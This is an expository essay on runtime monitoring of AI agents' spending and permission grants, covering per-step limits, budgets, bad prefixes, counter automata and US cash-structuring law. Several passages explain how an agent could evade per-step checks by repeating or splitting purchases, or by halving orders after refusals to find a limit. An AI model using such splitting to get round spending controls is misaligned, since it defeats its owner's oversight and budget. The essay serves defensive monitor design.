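# Harms that build up over many steps: totals, counts and rates as properties of action sequences

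## Action sequences, per-step checks and harms that accumulate

Programs that act on someone's behalf, including AI agents that buy services and change settings for a user, usually run under limits. The simplest limits apply to one action at a time, such as a ban on purchases above a certain price or on deleting certain files. These limits can't prevent some harms, because the harms result from a whole series of actions and not from any single one. Many small purchases can empty a company's account, and a program can collect minor permissions one by one until it can read and change nearly everything. The theory for handling such harms comes mostly from research in computer security on what a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run, and from the field of runtime verification. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, presents this field, which covers methods for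 following a system step by step as it runs and raising an alarm when its behaviour violates a specification.

### One agent, two limits

For example, an agent might manage a small company's computing. It rents machines from a cloud provider and requests access rights to the company's systems, such as the right to read a database or restart a server. The company limits each purchase to $100 and sets a $1,000 budget for all purchases together. If the agent rents eleven machines in separate purchases of $99, each purchase is within the $100 limit, but the total is $1,089, which exceeds the budget.

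An *action* here is one purchase or one request for a right. An *action sequence* is the ordered list of an agent's actions, and a *prefix* is any initial part of that list. The first three of the eleven purchases are a prefix, and so are the first ten. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes programs in general in the same way. It allows sequences to be finite or infinite and leaves open whether their items are single memory accesses or large operations. Infinite sequences are convenient for describing an agent that nobody has scheduled to stop.

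A *property* of sequences is a condition that each sequence meets or fails on its own. "All purchases together cost at most $1,000" is a property because the list of purchases is enough to check it. Some security rules are not properties. Schneider gives the example of information flow, where whether a secret leaks in one run depends partly on what the program would have done in other runs. If the agent would have rented different machines had some trade secret been different, its purchases reveal the secret, but nobody could detect this from one list of purchases.

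A *per-step check* is a fixed rule that allows or blocks an action by looking at that action alone. The $100 rule is a *per-step limit*, the numerical kind, which blocks any action whose cost is above a fixed number. *Cost* means the number assigned to an action for its contribution to a harm. In this example it is dollars, though it could as well be a unit of risk. The *total* after n actions is

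C(n) = c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ),

where c(aᵢ) is the cost of the i-th action, and the *budget*, written B, is the largest total that the rules permit.

Unlike a per-step check, a *monitor* has memory. It reads the actions one by one, stores some information about them, and gives a verdict after each. To check the budget, it needs to store only the total so far.

| Purchase | Cost | Total | Left of the budget | $100 limit | Monitor of the total |
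|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99 | $99 | $901 | pass | no violation yet |
| 2 | $99 | $198 | $802 | pass | no violation yet |
| 10 | $99 | $990 | $10 | pass | no violation yet |
| 11 | $99 | $1,089 | −$89 | pass | violation |

The verdict is "no violation yet" because the agent could still exceed its budget later. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) describes the usual setting as one with three possible verdicts: the run satisfies the specification, the run violates it, or it is too early to tell. Bollig proves that a definite verdict, if correct, holds for every continuation of the run. A budget monitor can therefore report a violation at any purchase, but it cannot report that the budget is satisfied while the agent can still buy things.

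Checking after the eleventh purchase also detects the violation only once the money has been spent. Schneider's mechanisms avoid this by stopping a program that is about to break the rule. For the company, this means adding the proposed $99 to the $990 already spent and comparing the total with the $1,000 limit before the order goes out.

The company might care about $1,000 in particular because its cloud provider suspends the whole account, including the company's web shop, once the bill passes that figure. In that case, the shop runs as well at $990 as at zero, but at $1,089 it is down. This is a *threshold harm*, one that is absent until a total, count or rate passes some value. The eleventh $99 purchase triggers the harm, but a per-step check can't distinguish it from the first, so rewording the rule wouldn't help unless it blocked $99 purchases altogether. The budget is separate from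 the threshold. The provider determines the threshold, but somebody at the company chose the budget and could carelessly have set it at $1,500.

Builders of agents already treat limits on single actions and limits on totals as different controls. Fireblocks, a company that signs digital payments for its customers, lists a per-purchase limit and a budget separately in its documentation, *x402 agent spending controls*, along with a list of approved vendors and an approval step for large amounts. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that offer help unasked, makes the same separation mathematically. The agent must keep its accumulated costs within several budgets, and every action must also be admissible when it is taken. The agent may therefore be allowed to take a high-cost action but not one that needs the user's consent. The paper also converts each budget into a price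 per unit of cost, so that the agent can compare actions one at a time. When the conditions for that conversion fail, the result is only a candidate plan, and its totals must be checked separately.

### Sums, counts and rates

The $1,000 budget limits a *sum*. Access rights have no price, so the company limits their *count* instead, granting the agent at most 20. Formally, a count is a sum in which every grant adds 1 and every other action adds 0, and much of the theory of sums still applies. But a count gives the same weight to the right to read the canteen menu and the right to delete the customer database.

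A *rate* is a cost or a number of events per unit of time, or per number of steps. Suppose the company allows five grants a day. Twenty grants in one afternoon break that rule, though the count has only just reached its limit. Five grants a day for thirty days never break it but leave the agent with 150 rights, so neither limit can replace the other. Measuring a rate over time also requires information that the list of actions lacks, since the same twenty grants in the same order may take an afternoon or a year. Bollig's notes add this information by using timed sequences, in which each event has a timestamp and the timestamps never decrease.

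Commercial documentation uses these words a little differently. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes a gateway between applications and the AI models they call. There, "rate limiting" caps the number of requests, whereas a spend limit adds up the dollar cost of each request and blocks further ones when the sum reaches the limit within a time window. Because the sum resets with each window, a spend limit restricts the rate of spending but not the lifetime total. A $1,000 daily limit, for example, permits $30,000 in a thirty-day month. Circle, which provides payment wallets for agents, lets the owner set a cap per transaction together with daily, weekly and monthly caps. A monthly cap far below thirty times the daily one prevents most of this accumulation within a month, but over several years it still limits only the rate of spending.

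### Harms of order

Some sequences are harmful because of the order of their steps. Schneider's standard example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. Each action is harmless on its own, but a message sent after the read may leak the file's contents. In the company's case, the agent may post a question on a public forum before it reads the customer database, but not after, because the post could then contain customer data.

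The two sorts of harm can be told apart by reordering the actions. The eleven purchases total $1,089 in any order, but the danger from the read and the post disappears if they are swapped. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, give a clear example of a rule that depends on order, which is that a program must not request a resource a second time before it has received a grant. The sequence request, grant, request, grant obeys this rule, while request, request, grant, grant breaks it, even though both contain two requests and two grants. A rate limit on granting rights does depend on when the grants happen, but if every grant counts as one, it doesn't matter which right is granted first.

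Per-step checks also miss harms that depend on the order of actions, because they don't remember earlier steps. Very little memory is needed to catch these harms. Schneider's monitor for the file rule has only two states, "no file read" and "a file has been read", and it rejects any send in the second state. Tracking a running total may take more memory, since the total may pass through a great many values before the budget runs out. Real rules can combine order and totals, as when a company allows the agent only $200 of purchases after it has gained access to the payment system.

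### From a number to a verdict

"Never send after reading" is a yes-or-no property, defined mathematically as the set of sequences that obey it. A *quantitative property* gives each sequence a value. For example, Boker and colleagues describe one that assigns to every run of a server the longest wait between a request and its grant. The total spent is also a quantitative property. Its value is $1,089 for the eleven purchases and infinite for an agent that rents a $99 machine every day without end.

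Setting a budget B turns the quantitative property into a yes-or-no property, which holds when the value is at most B. The eleven purchases fail with B at $1,000 and pass with B at $1,200, although their total is the same in both cases. A single way of adding up costs therefore gives many yes-or-no properties, one for each budget.

The conversion loses information, because totals of $1,001 and $50,000 both become "no". Little is lost if the only harm is the suspended web shop, since both totals suspend it. But if each additional dollar does more damage, the difference between the two totals is most of what the company would want to know.

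Both treatments appear in research on language-model agents. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can keep track of a budget, adds up cost turn by turn. It distinguishes an internal budget, which covers the computation used for the model's own reasoning, from an external one, which covers costs that the agent commits in its surroundings, such as stock that fills a warehouse. The rented machines would fall under the external budget. The internal budget has a total cap, and a run that exceeds it by any amount is cut off and counts as a failure. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) instead tracks the remaining balance. If b is the balance before an action and κ is the action's cost, the balance afterwards is b − κ, and this figure appears in the text the agent reads at each turn. Most of the paper's training methods let the balance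 fall below zero so that the agent can learn from overspending. An agent in the company's position would see −$89 after the eleventh purchase.

### Bad prefixes

In *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999), Kupferman and Vardi define a *bad prefix* as a finite sequence that no continuation can make satisfy the property. For example, if the property is being all zeros or all ones, any finite sequence that contains both a 0 and a 1 is a bad prefix. A property is a *safety property* when every sequence that violates it has a bad prefix. This is a technical term, and a safety property need not involve danger in the everyday sense.

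The first ten purchases are not a bad prefix for the $1,000 budget, because the agent could stop there, or take only free actions, and the total would stay at $990. The first eleven are a bad prefix, because their total exceeds $1,000 and no later action can lower it. The same reasoning holds for any budget B, provided costs are never negative.

1. Suppose the total of a sequence is above B. If the sequence is finite, it is itself a prefix with a total above B.
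2. If it is infinite, its total is the smallest value that none of the running totals C(1), C(2), … exceeds. Were all the running totals at most B, that smallest value would be at most B as well, which contradicts the supposition. So C(n) is above B for some n.
3. Every later action adds zero or more. Whatever follows the first n actions, the total therefore stays above B, and those n actions are a bad prefix.

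Boker and colleagues prove a general version for quantitative properties. If the value of a whole sequence is at most v exactly when a value computed for each finite prefix is at most v, then every false claim of the form "the value is at most v" can be refuted after finitely many steps. The converse also holds. They call such properties "co-safe" because they reserve "safe" for claims that a value is *at least* v. The yes-or-no property "the total is at most B" is still a safety property in Kupferman and Vardi's sense.

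The proof requires that no cost is negative, and a refund is a negative cost. If the agent can return a machine for $99, it can still bring the total back to $990 after the eleventh purchase, so that purchase does not permanently break a rule limiting the final total to $1,000. It does permanently break a rule that the total must never exceed $1,000. Only the second rule helps a company whose shop goes down as soon as the bill passes $1,000.

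Long contracts cause the opposite problem. Suppose the agent signs a twelve-month lease at $99 a month, with no way to cancel. It has paid $99 so far and will pay $1,188 in total. Under Kupferman and Vardi's definition, the signature does not yet complete a bad prefix, because they count every conceivable continuation, including one in which the payments just stop. It does under Bollig's definition, which counts only continuations that the system can actually produce. A monitor that adds up payments as they fall due would raise an alarm in the eleventh month. If it counted the whole $1,188 at the signature, it would raise the alarm immediately, but the $100 limit would then have blocked the lease anyway.

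Some rules have no bad prefix. Schneider's example is the rule that nobody is denied a resource forever, since access might still come after any wait, however long. With a maximum waiting time, the rule becomes a safety property, which is violated if the time runs out before access is granted. Long-run averages behave like the rule without a maximum. Boker and colleagues show that finitely many steps can never refute a claim that the average response time over an infinite run is at most, or at least, some value. If the company required the agent to spend at most $50 a day on average over the long run, even extreme overspending in the first week would not prove a violation, because enough idle days would bring the average back down. The limit of five access rights in any one day does have bad prefixes, because a sixth grant before midnight breaks it whatever the agent does later.

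## Why no fixed limit on single steps can enforce a budget

The company's $100 limit allowed eleven purchases of $99, which together exceeded the $1,000 budget. Short proofs show that neither a lower limit nor a cleverer rule about which purchases to allow solves this problem in general. A per-step check *enforces* a budget B if every sequence of allowed actions has a total of at most B. As before, no cost is negative.

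### Repeating one allowed action

Suppose a check allows an action with a cost c above zero, and the agent can repeat that action as often as it likes. Then n repetitions cost n × c, which exceeds the budget B whenever n is greater than B/c. For the $99 machine, B/c is about 10.1, so eleven purchases are enough to break the budget. A $1 purchase takes 1,001 repetitions, and a one-cent purchase takes 100,001.

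So if the agent can repeat every action and the sequence has no length limit, only free actions are safe to allow. A check that allows only free actions enforces the budget, since the total stays at zero, but it also prevents the company's agent from buying anything.

The proof doesn't depend on how the check works. The check could be a price limit, a list of approved vendors, or an accountant, as long as the accountant knows nothing about the other orders and always gives the same answer to the same order. If this accountant approves one $99 machine, they will also approve the eleventh, however skilled they are at judging single purchases.

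### Runs of a known length

If the agent will take at most H steps, however, a per-step limit L enforces the budget B if and only if L is at most B/H.

1. If L is at most B/H, then H steps cost at most H × L, which is at most B. A shorter run costs no more than that.
2. If L is above B/H, the agent can spend L at every one of its H steps. The total is H × L, which is above B.

With B = $1,000 and H = 500, the highest safe limit is $2. At $2.01, 500 purchases would come to $1,005.

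The $2 limit also blocks a single $500 purchase, even though it would use only half the budget. B/H is safe only because it is set for the case where every step spends the maximum, which rarely happens in real runs. An agent that makes ten purchases and uses its other 490 steps to read files and change settings can spend at most $20 under this limit, or 2% of the budget.

H also has to include every step that draws on the same budget. If the company runs five copies of the agent for 500 steps each, the safe limit falls to $0.40 per step. If somebody restarts a single agent after 500 steps, the second run can spend another $1,000.

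Step 2 of the proof assumes that the agent can find something to buy at the limit. If the cheapest machine costs $99, a limit of $50 is also safe for 500 steps, but only because it blocks every purchase.

### Splitting one large purchase

A per-step limit above zero can no longer block every purchase once the agent can split its purchases into arbitrarily small ones. For any such limit, some sequence of purchases stays within the limit at each step and still exceeds the budget.

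To prove this, let L be the limit on a single step, and suppose a purchase costs more than B, such as $1,089 worth of computing. If the purchase is split into k equal parts, where k is a whole number of at least 1,089/L, each part costs at most L, but the total is still $1,089. With a $10 limit, 109 parts of just under $10 each are enough.

The argument from splitting resembles the argument from repetition, since both have the form "for every … there is …". In the argument from repetition, for every allowed action with a positive cost, there is a number of repetitions that breaks the budget. This holds even if every machine costs $99. In the argument from splitting, for every limit on single steps, there is a costly sequence whose steps all stay under it. This requires small purchases. It would be false if every machine cost $99, because no costly sequence could stay under a $50 limit.

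Reversing the order makes both statements false. No single number of repetitions is enough to break the budget for every costly action. A million repetitions at one cent cost $10,000, but at a tenth of a cent they cost exactly $1,000, which is within the budget. No single sequence breaks the budget while passing every limit either, because it would have to contain a step with a positive cost, and a limit of half that cost would block the step.

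The agent must therefore know the limit or find it out, which is easy, to fit its purchases to it. Suppose the agent asks for $1,089 of computing and halves its order after every refusal. The $100 limit blocks the first four orders, the fourth for about $136, and allows the fifth, for about $68. Sixteen orders of that size add up to the original amount. Four refusals followed by sixteen near-identical orders would look odd to anybody who saw them together, but a per-step check keeps no record of them.

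### What changes without each premise

The arguments from repetition and from splitting draw on four premises:

- The agent can repeat the actions that the check allows.
- The agent can divide costs into amounts as small as it likes.
- Nobody has fixed the length of the sequence.
- The check has only the action itself to go on.

An agent can exceed a budget by repeating a permitted step, even if it can't divide anything, or by splitting its spending into smaller purchases, even if it can't repeat any of them, since the purchases may all be different. Both arguments hold only if the number of steps has no fixed limit and each step is checked without reference to earlier ones.

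**Actions that happen only once.** Suppose the company approves ten named software licences at $99 each, and the vendor will sell each of them only once. The agent can then spend at most $990, however long it runs. Even an endless list of one-off purchases can stay below $1,000 if they cost $500, $250, $125 and so on, each half the one before. But somebody has to prevent the same purchase from being made twice. Here the vendor does so by keeping a record of past sales, which the check on single steps lacks.

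Suppose every action that isn't free costs at least some amount m. A limit below m on each action then enforces the budget, but only by blocking every action that costs anything. With prices in whole cents, the company would need a limit below one cent, so the gain is small. A minimum cost is more useful to someone who can count actions, because at most B/m actions that aren't free fit within the budget B. That is ten actions if m is $99, and 100,000 if m is one cent.

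**A short, fixed length.** The company's $100 limit is B/H for a run of ten purchases. It would have worked for an agent that stopped after ten machines, but it failed because this agent bought an eleventh. The limit is enough when something like the end of a contract or the vendor closing stops the agent after ten purchases. A program that counts purchases and refuses the eleventh has memory, so it could have added up the prices instead.

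Suppose the company puts $1,000 on a prepaid card and allows any purchase that costs no more than the remaining balance. The rule stays the same as the balance falls. No allowed purchase can take the balance below zero, so total spending never exceeds $1,000. The agent can now buy the $500 machine, or ten $99 machines and a $10 item. The rule for each purchase is as simple as a price limit because the bank keeps track of the balance.

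The card protects the budget only if the agent pays for everything with it, nobody tops it up, and each order reduces the balance before the next order is checked. If the card has $100 left, two $99 orders sent at the same moment might both pass.

In principle, a check can enforce a budget with less information than the balance. Suppose it knows only how many steps have passed, and the company sets the limit at $500 for the first step and halves it at each step after that. The limits always add up to less than $1,000, so the agent can never exceed a $1,000 budget. But the rule is a bad one, because the limit is below one cent from the seventeenth step on, and an agent that bought nothing in the first sixteen steps can never buy anything.

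### Lower limits and random inspection

A low per-step limit does help somewhat, because it lengthens the sequence needed to break the budget. If that takes 501 purchases instead of eleven, a person has more chances to notice. But software can act quickly, and at one purchase a second, 501 purchases take less than nine minutes.

Lowering the limit also blocks more ordinary work. A $100 limit blocks the harmless $500 machine. A $50 limit also blocks the $99 machines, including the ten that fit within the budget, and a $2 limit blocks nearly everything the company hired the agent to buy. The company can trade missed harm against blocked work, but no limit above zero eliminates both.

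The other common reply is random inspection. Suppose an inspector examines each action with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that n repetitions all escape inspection is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one inspection is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

This gets close to certainty as n grows. Inspection also works well with a per-step limit, because a lower limit forces the agent to take more steps, as the following figures for an inspection rate of 1% show.

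| Limit per purchase | Fewest purchases that break the $1,000 budget | Chance of at least one inspection by then |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 3 | 3% |
| $100 | 11 | 10% |
| $10 | 101 | 64% |
| $2 | 501 | 99% |

An agent can get around a price limit by splitting a large purchase into smaller ones, but each extra purchase gives the inspector another chance to catch the agent. Inspection therefore improves on a limit alone, particularly where an agent would have to make thousands of tiny purchases to do any damage.

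Still, inspection doesn't cap the total. Unless q is 1, the agent has some chance of reaching any given sum without an inspection. With $99 purchases and a 1% rate, the first inspection comes on average at the hundredth purchase, when the agent has spent $9,900. In about one run in twenty, the agent makes 298 purchases, worth $29,502, before the first inspection.

The formula also gives the chance that an inspector looks at a purchase, which is different from the chance of finding the overspending. One look is enough if each act is wrong in itself, such as copying a secret file, but each $99 purchase is permitted. To find the overspending, the inspector has to add up the account's past purchases, as a monitor would, but at random moments. Even then the company may find out late. At a 1% audit rate, the first such audit after the agent has broken the budget comes on average at the 110th purchase,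 when $10,890 has been spent. At a 10% rate, it comes on average at the 20th, when $1,980 has been spent. The company can reduce the average overspending by paying for more audits, but it can't guarantee a maximum unless it checks every purchase.

### The $10,000 cash report

American banks have worked with a limit on single transactions for more than fifty years, and its history closely follows the argument from splitting. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a law against money laundering, banks report large cash transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury. eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, the current rule in the government's online regulations, requires a report of each deposit, withdrawal or other cash transaction "of more than $10,000". Exceeding the limit triggers a report rather than blocking the transaction,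 but splitting avoids it in the same way. Somebody with $50,000 in cash can make five deposits of exactly $10,000 without any single deposit exceeding the limit.

The Treasury set the $10,000 figure in 1972, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In October 1986 Congress made splitting a crime. The statute, 31 U.S.C. 5324 (GovInfo, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*), forbids anyone to "structure" a transaction to evade the report. The penalty is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The maximum prison term rises to ten years if the person is also breaking another federal law, or if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

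The eCFR defines structuring to include transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. The cash need not exceed $10,000 at any one institution on any one day. The act is a crime because of its purpose, which nobody can determine from a single deposit.

Even two deposits often don't show whether a customer is structuring. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. It tells banks not to assume structuring, but to look at the nature of the transactions, the account's history and other information about the customer. A shop with steady takings might make exactly these deposits. In interviews with GAO, banks also described customers who break up a large transaction after learning about the report, because they dislike giving personal details. That may count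 as structuring, in which case the bank must report them as suspicious.

The Treasury's second response to splitting, in 1987, was to require banks to add transactions together. Under 31 CFR 1010.313 (eCFR, *Aggregation*), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. All of the bank's domestic branches count together, and a weekend deposit counts towards the next business day. The person with $50,000 who visits five branches on a Tuesday now exceeds the $10,000 threshold with the second deposit.

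This running total replaces the per-step check and catches what the 1972 rule missed. It still leaves gaps, because the total restarts every business day and covers only one institution. A customer who deposits $9,900 every weekday puts in $49,500 a week without exceeding the threshold on any day. FinCEN's ruling *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) confirms that banks need not add such deposits together for the cash report, since they fall on different business days. A customer who chose the amounts to avoid the report is still structuring, and under the ruling, banks should have systems to detect the pattern and report it as suspicious. The law therefore uses a sum within each day and human judgement across days. According to GAO's study, banks filed more than 500,000 reports of suspected structuring below the threshold in 2023, but nobody knows how much structuring went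 unreported.

Officials have also tried moving the reporting threshold, and the results fit the trade-off between missed harm and blocked work. In March 2025 FinCEN lowered it to $200 for money services businesses, such as firms that cash checks or send money abroad, in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border. About 1.3 million people live there, and American Banker's *FinCEN tightens rules for transactions near the southern border* predicted that the order would make ordinary transactions such as cashing checks harder. Six months later FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 to reduce the "burden on legitimate businesses", according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. The order now in force runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027 and covers cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 in parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico, according to the law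 firm Orrick's summary, *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026). Congress evidently expected people to split transactions to stay under these lower thresholds too, since the crime of structuring includes evading such orders.

The general threshold is still $10,000. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reported in September 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told lawmakers his department was working on increases. Institutions filed 20.9 million cash reports in fiscal year 2023, and GAO calculates that a $20,000 threshold would have cut that number by 65%. Law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of the reports from the previous ten years through FinCEN's portal, which suggests that most of the reports are of little use. But an estimated 76% of the agencies thought a higher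 threshold would make it harder to fight crime, and a count of opened reports can't measure how many people the threshold deters.

Adding up transactions takes extra work, because a bank must record small ones before it knows whether they will matter. GAO found that banks disagreed about how far this duty goes. Some recorded who made every cash transaction, some started at a low amount such as $500, and three large banks recorded this only above $10,000. If one person pays $4,000 into each of three customers' accounts on the same day, a bank that doesn't record who made the deposits can't tell that one person brought in $12,000.

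## Counts: automata with counters

Any monitor that enforces a limit on a count has to store information between steps, as a bank does when it adds up a customer's deposits. Automata theory, the branch of computer science that studies simple abstract machines, can show exactly how much information the monitor has to store. The example here is a rule that the company's agent may receive at most B grants of write access (permission to change the data in a system).

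### Counting with states

A *finite automaton* has a fixed, finite set of states and no other memory. It begins in a start state, and a table gives the next state for each combination of current state and incoming action. To use the automaton as a monitor, its designer marks some states as violations. For B = 3, five states are enough:

```
start → 0 ──grant──→ 1 ──grant──→ 2 ──grant──→ 3 ──grant──→ violation
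```

States 0 to 3 are live, meaning that the sequence so far obeys the rule, and each state's number is the number of grants so far. Any action other than a grant of write access leaves the state unchanged. No transition leads out of the violation state, because nothing the agent does later can undo a fourth grant. For any B, the same design has B + 2 states, of which B + 1 are live and one is the violation state.

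No finite automaton can enforce the rule with fewer states:

1. Take the B + 2 sequences that consist of 0, 1, 2, … up to B + 1 grants and nothing else.
2. Pick any two of them, with i grants and j grants, where i is less than j. Add B + 1 − j further grants to both. The sequence that had j grants now has B + 1 and violates the rule. The other has B + 1 − (j − i), which is at most B, so it obeys the rule.
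3. If both sequences had led to the same state, the same extra grants would have taken the automaton to the same state again. It would then give both the same verdict, and one verdict would be wrong.
4. The B + 2 sequences therefore lead to B + 2 different states.

Suppose B = 3, and compare a sequence containing two grants with one containing three. One more grant brings the totals to three, which is allowed, and four, which is not. This distinguishes the two sequences only if nothing else that matters follows.

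Raising the alarm late doesn't save any states either. In *A Theory of Register Monitors*, Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç (2018) study monitors that have no violation state and halt when no transition is available, so B + 1 states are enough for this rule. Some of these monitors halt only a few steps after the violation. They prove that a finite monitor of this kind will halt immediately if we delete the states from which it can take only finitely many more steps.

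### From states to bits

With B = 1,000 the automaton has 1,002 states, but the current state fits in ten bits, because ten bits have 1,024 possible values. A limit of a million needs 1,000,002 states but only 20 bits. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how much memory a monitor needs. It matters more for an analysis that goes through the states one at a time.

The number of states grows much faster when the company limits several kinds of permission separately. Suppose there are five kinds (to read, write, delete, restart, and give rights to others), and the agent may receive at most nine grants of each. Each live state then records five digits, one for each kind, which gives 100,000 combinations, from 00000 to 99999. None is redundant, because if two combinations differ in the number of delete rights, for instance, enough further grants of delete rights will take one over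 the limit while the other stays within it.

Five small counters can replace the large automaton. Each has eleven states, one for each count from 0 to 9 and one for a violation, so it fits in four bits and all five take 20. The large automaton's state would fit in 17 bits, so the counters use slightly more memory. But they are far easier to write down, since the designer needs five copies of one small machine instead of a table with 100,001 rows. With ten kinds of permission, the table would have more than ten billion rows, and the counters would take 40 bits.

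The company could instead set one limit of 45 for all kinds together. That takes 46 live states and a single counter, but it allows the agent to collect 45 delete rights.

### Limits that no finite automaton can enforce

All these automata depend on a limit that is fixed before they are built. Suppose the company instead requires a manager's approval for each grant, so the number of grants must never exceed the number of approvals so far. Ferrère and colleagues' standard example of a rule that no finite automaton can monitor has this form, with requests in place of approvals.

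To see why, suppose that an automaton with k states could do it. The k + 1 sequences with 0 to k approvals can't all lead to different states, so two of them, with i and j approvals (i < j), lead to the same state. If j grants follow, the sequence with j approvals obeys the rule and the one with i approvals violates it, but the automaton accepts both or rejects both.

The proof also covers a limit that a manager sets while the system is running, since each approval in effect raises the limit by one. A finite automaton can enforce any given limit, but no single finite automaton works for all of them. If the company promises never to give more than 1,000 approvals, a finite automaton is enough.

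Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking they are finite automata. This hardly matters for counting in practice, because a 64-bit counter that went up once every nanosecond would take more than 580 years to overflow. The proof rules out a fixed table of states, but a program can easily store two numbers and compare them.

A small change to a rule can decide whether a finite automaton is enough. Suppose grants must never exceed revocations by more than 3. If revocations can come first, the number of grants minus the number of revocations can fall without limit. After 1,000 revocations the agent may receive 1,003 grants, and after 1,001 it may receive 1,004, so every number of revocations needs its own state. The rule would also be bad, because the agent could gain real rights by revoking rights it never had.

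Now suppose that the system can revoke only rights that the agent holds. Then d is the number of rights the agent currently holds, so it can't fall below zero. The only live values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the five states in the diagram are enough, with an arrow back to the previous live state for each revocation.

In *Monitorability Under Assumptions* (2020), Henzinger and Saraç study savings of this kind in general. They present a property that takes k counters to monitor, but only k − ℓ if the designer can rely on an assumption that itself takes ℓ counters to check. The rule about revocations is a simple case with k and ℓ both equal to 1, if a counter can go down as well as up. The saving is only as reliable as the assumption, but here the company can check the assumption with just one more state, a sixth, which the automaton enters if a revocation arrives when d is zero. Entering that state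 means the assumption has failed and the automaton's later verdicts on the original rule would be worthless.

### Counters and registers

Ferrère and colleagues define a *register monitor* as a finite automaton with a fixed number of registers, each of which can hold a whole number of any size. All registers start at zero. Every transition has a test, such as "x equals y", and an update, such as "add 1 to x". The monitor takes a transition only if its test holds, and it reports a violation by halting when no transition is possible.

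A *counter monitor* is a register monitor whose only operations are adding one and testing whether two registers are equal. For the rule about approvals, it can count approvals in x and grants in y, and halt if a grant arrives when the two are equal. A single register would be enough if the monitor could also subtract one. It would add one for each approval, subtract one for each grant, and signal a violation if a grant arrived when the register was at zero.

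The *counter machines* in *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, by Henzinger and Saraç, can also reset a register to zero and test whether one register is at least as large as another. After each action they output zero, infinity or the value of a register. If the agent has received 17 grants so far, such a machine can output 17, whereas a counter monitor can output only yes or no.

The number of counters a monitor needs depends on the rule. Suppose the agent files requests, a manager approves them, and the system then grants them. Approvals must never exceed requests, and grants must never exceed approvals. Ferrère and colleagues prove that monitoring this rule takes three counters, and that adding another type of event to such a chain always takes one more.

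Their proof compares two growth rates. A monitor for the chain has to track two gaps, one between requests and approvals and one between approvals and grants. The number of combinations of these gaps after n actions grows in proportion to n². A monitor with two counters can only compare them with each other, so its behaviour depends only on its state and the difference between the counters. The number of possible differences grows only in proportion to n. For a long enough sequence, the monitor therefore cannot distinguish all the combinations, and no number of extra states makes up for the missing counter. If counters can also go down, each can hold one gap directly, so two are enough for this chain.

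A monitor has to be ready for the next action after a fixed number of instructions, so it can't make up for a missing counter with long calculations. The classical result that a machine with two counters can compute anything a computer can doesn't apply to monitors, because it allows the machine any number of steps between one input and the next.

Ferrère and colleagues also let a monitor add one register to another. With this operation, six registers are enough to monitor every safety property that a computer could check, although the monitor may raise the alarm late. By doubling a register at each step, the monitor can store the whole history of actions as the binary digits of one number. That number may have n digits after n actions, while a counter needs only about log₂ n, so six such registers can take far more memory than a hundred counters.

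### Measuring the longest wait

Henzinger and Saraç work out how many counters it takes to measure the longest wait, in steps, between a request and its grant. The obvious design has one counter for the current wait and another for the longest wait so far, but a counter machine can't copy a number from one counter to another when a new record occurs.

Their solution uses two counters, x and y, and always outputs y. While x is below y, the machine counts the current wait in x. Once x reaches y, the current wait equals the record, so the machine resets x to zero and counts any further steps in y. Suppose the record is three steps and the next request waits five. The machine counts the first three steps in x and the last two in y, which ends at five. If the request after that waits two steps, x reaches two and y stays at five.

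To report the longest wait for each of two kinds of request, such as requests for access and requests for refunds, the machine needs at least four counters, and four are enough. When a request of each kind is pending, the machine has to track the current wait and the longest wait so far for both kinds. These four numbers can vary independently, so after n steps the number of situations the machine has to distinguish grows in proportion to n⁴, while the number of possible contents of three counters grows only in proportion to n³. If only one request can be pending at a time, three counters are enough, because both kinds can share the counter for the current wait.

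For some properties no finite number of counters is enough, but each additional counter can improve the machine's answer. Henzinger and Saraç construct an example with infinitely many event types, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, in which no type may occur more often than the type before it. The machine has to report how many events pass before the first violation. With finitely many counters it can compare only finitely many pairs of types, so it misses some violations. They prove that for any machine with k counters that gives a bound on the right answer, some machine with k + 1 counters gives a better bound.

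"Better" in this theorem means only that the larger machine is never less accurate in the long run and is more accurate on at least one sequence. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is or how often it occurs. It does describe a real difficulty for a company whose new software keeps adding kinds of permission, because a monitor with a fixed number of counters will eventually be unable to track each kind separately.

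### Monitoring with too little memory

A monitor with too little memory for exact answers can still be useful if its designer knows whether it errs towards false alarms or missed violations. A *saturating counter* stays at its highest value instead of returning to zero. For a fixed limit B, a counter that saturates at B + 1 can always tell whether the limit has been exceeded, and the automaton in the diagram works this way. Suppose instead that the limit is nine grants but the counter has only three bits, so it stops at 7. The value 7 then means "seven or more". If the monitor raises an alarm at 7, the alarm is false when the agent has received seven, eight or nine grants. If it doesn't, it misses every violation. The company can lower the limit to six, which three bits can track exactly. A counter that wraps round is the worst choice, because it would show 2 after ten grants.

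Henzinger and Saraç show that a machine with k states that measures the longest wait can count only up to some number no larger than k. For longer waits, its output is too low, and each additional state extends its range by one.

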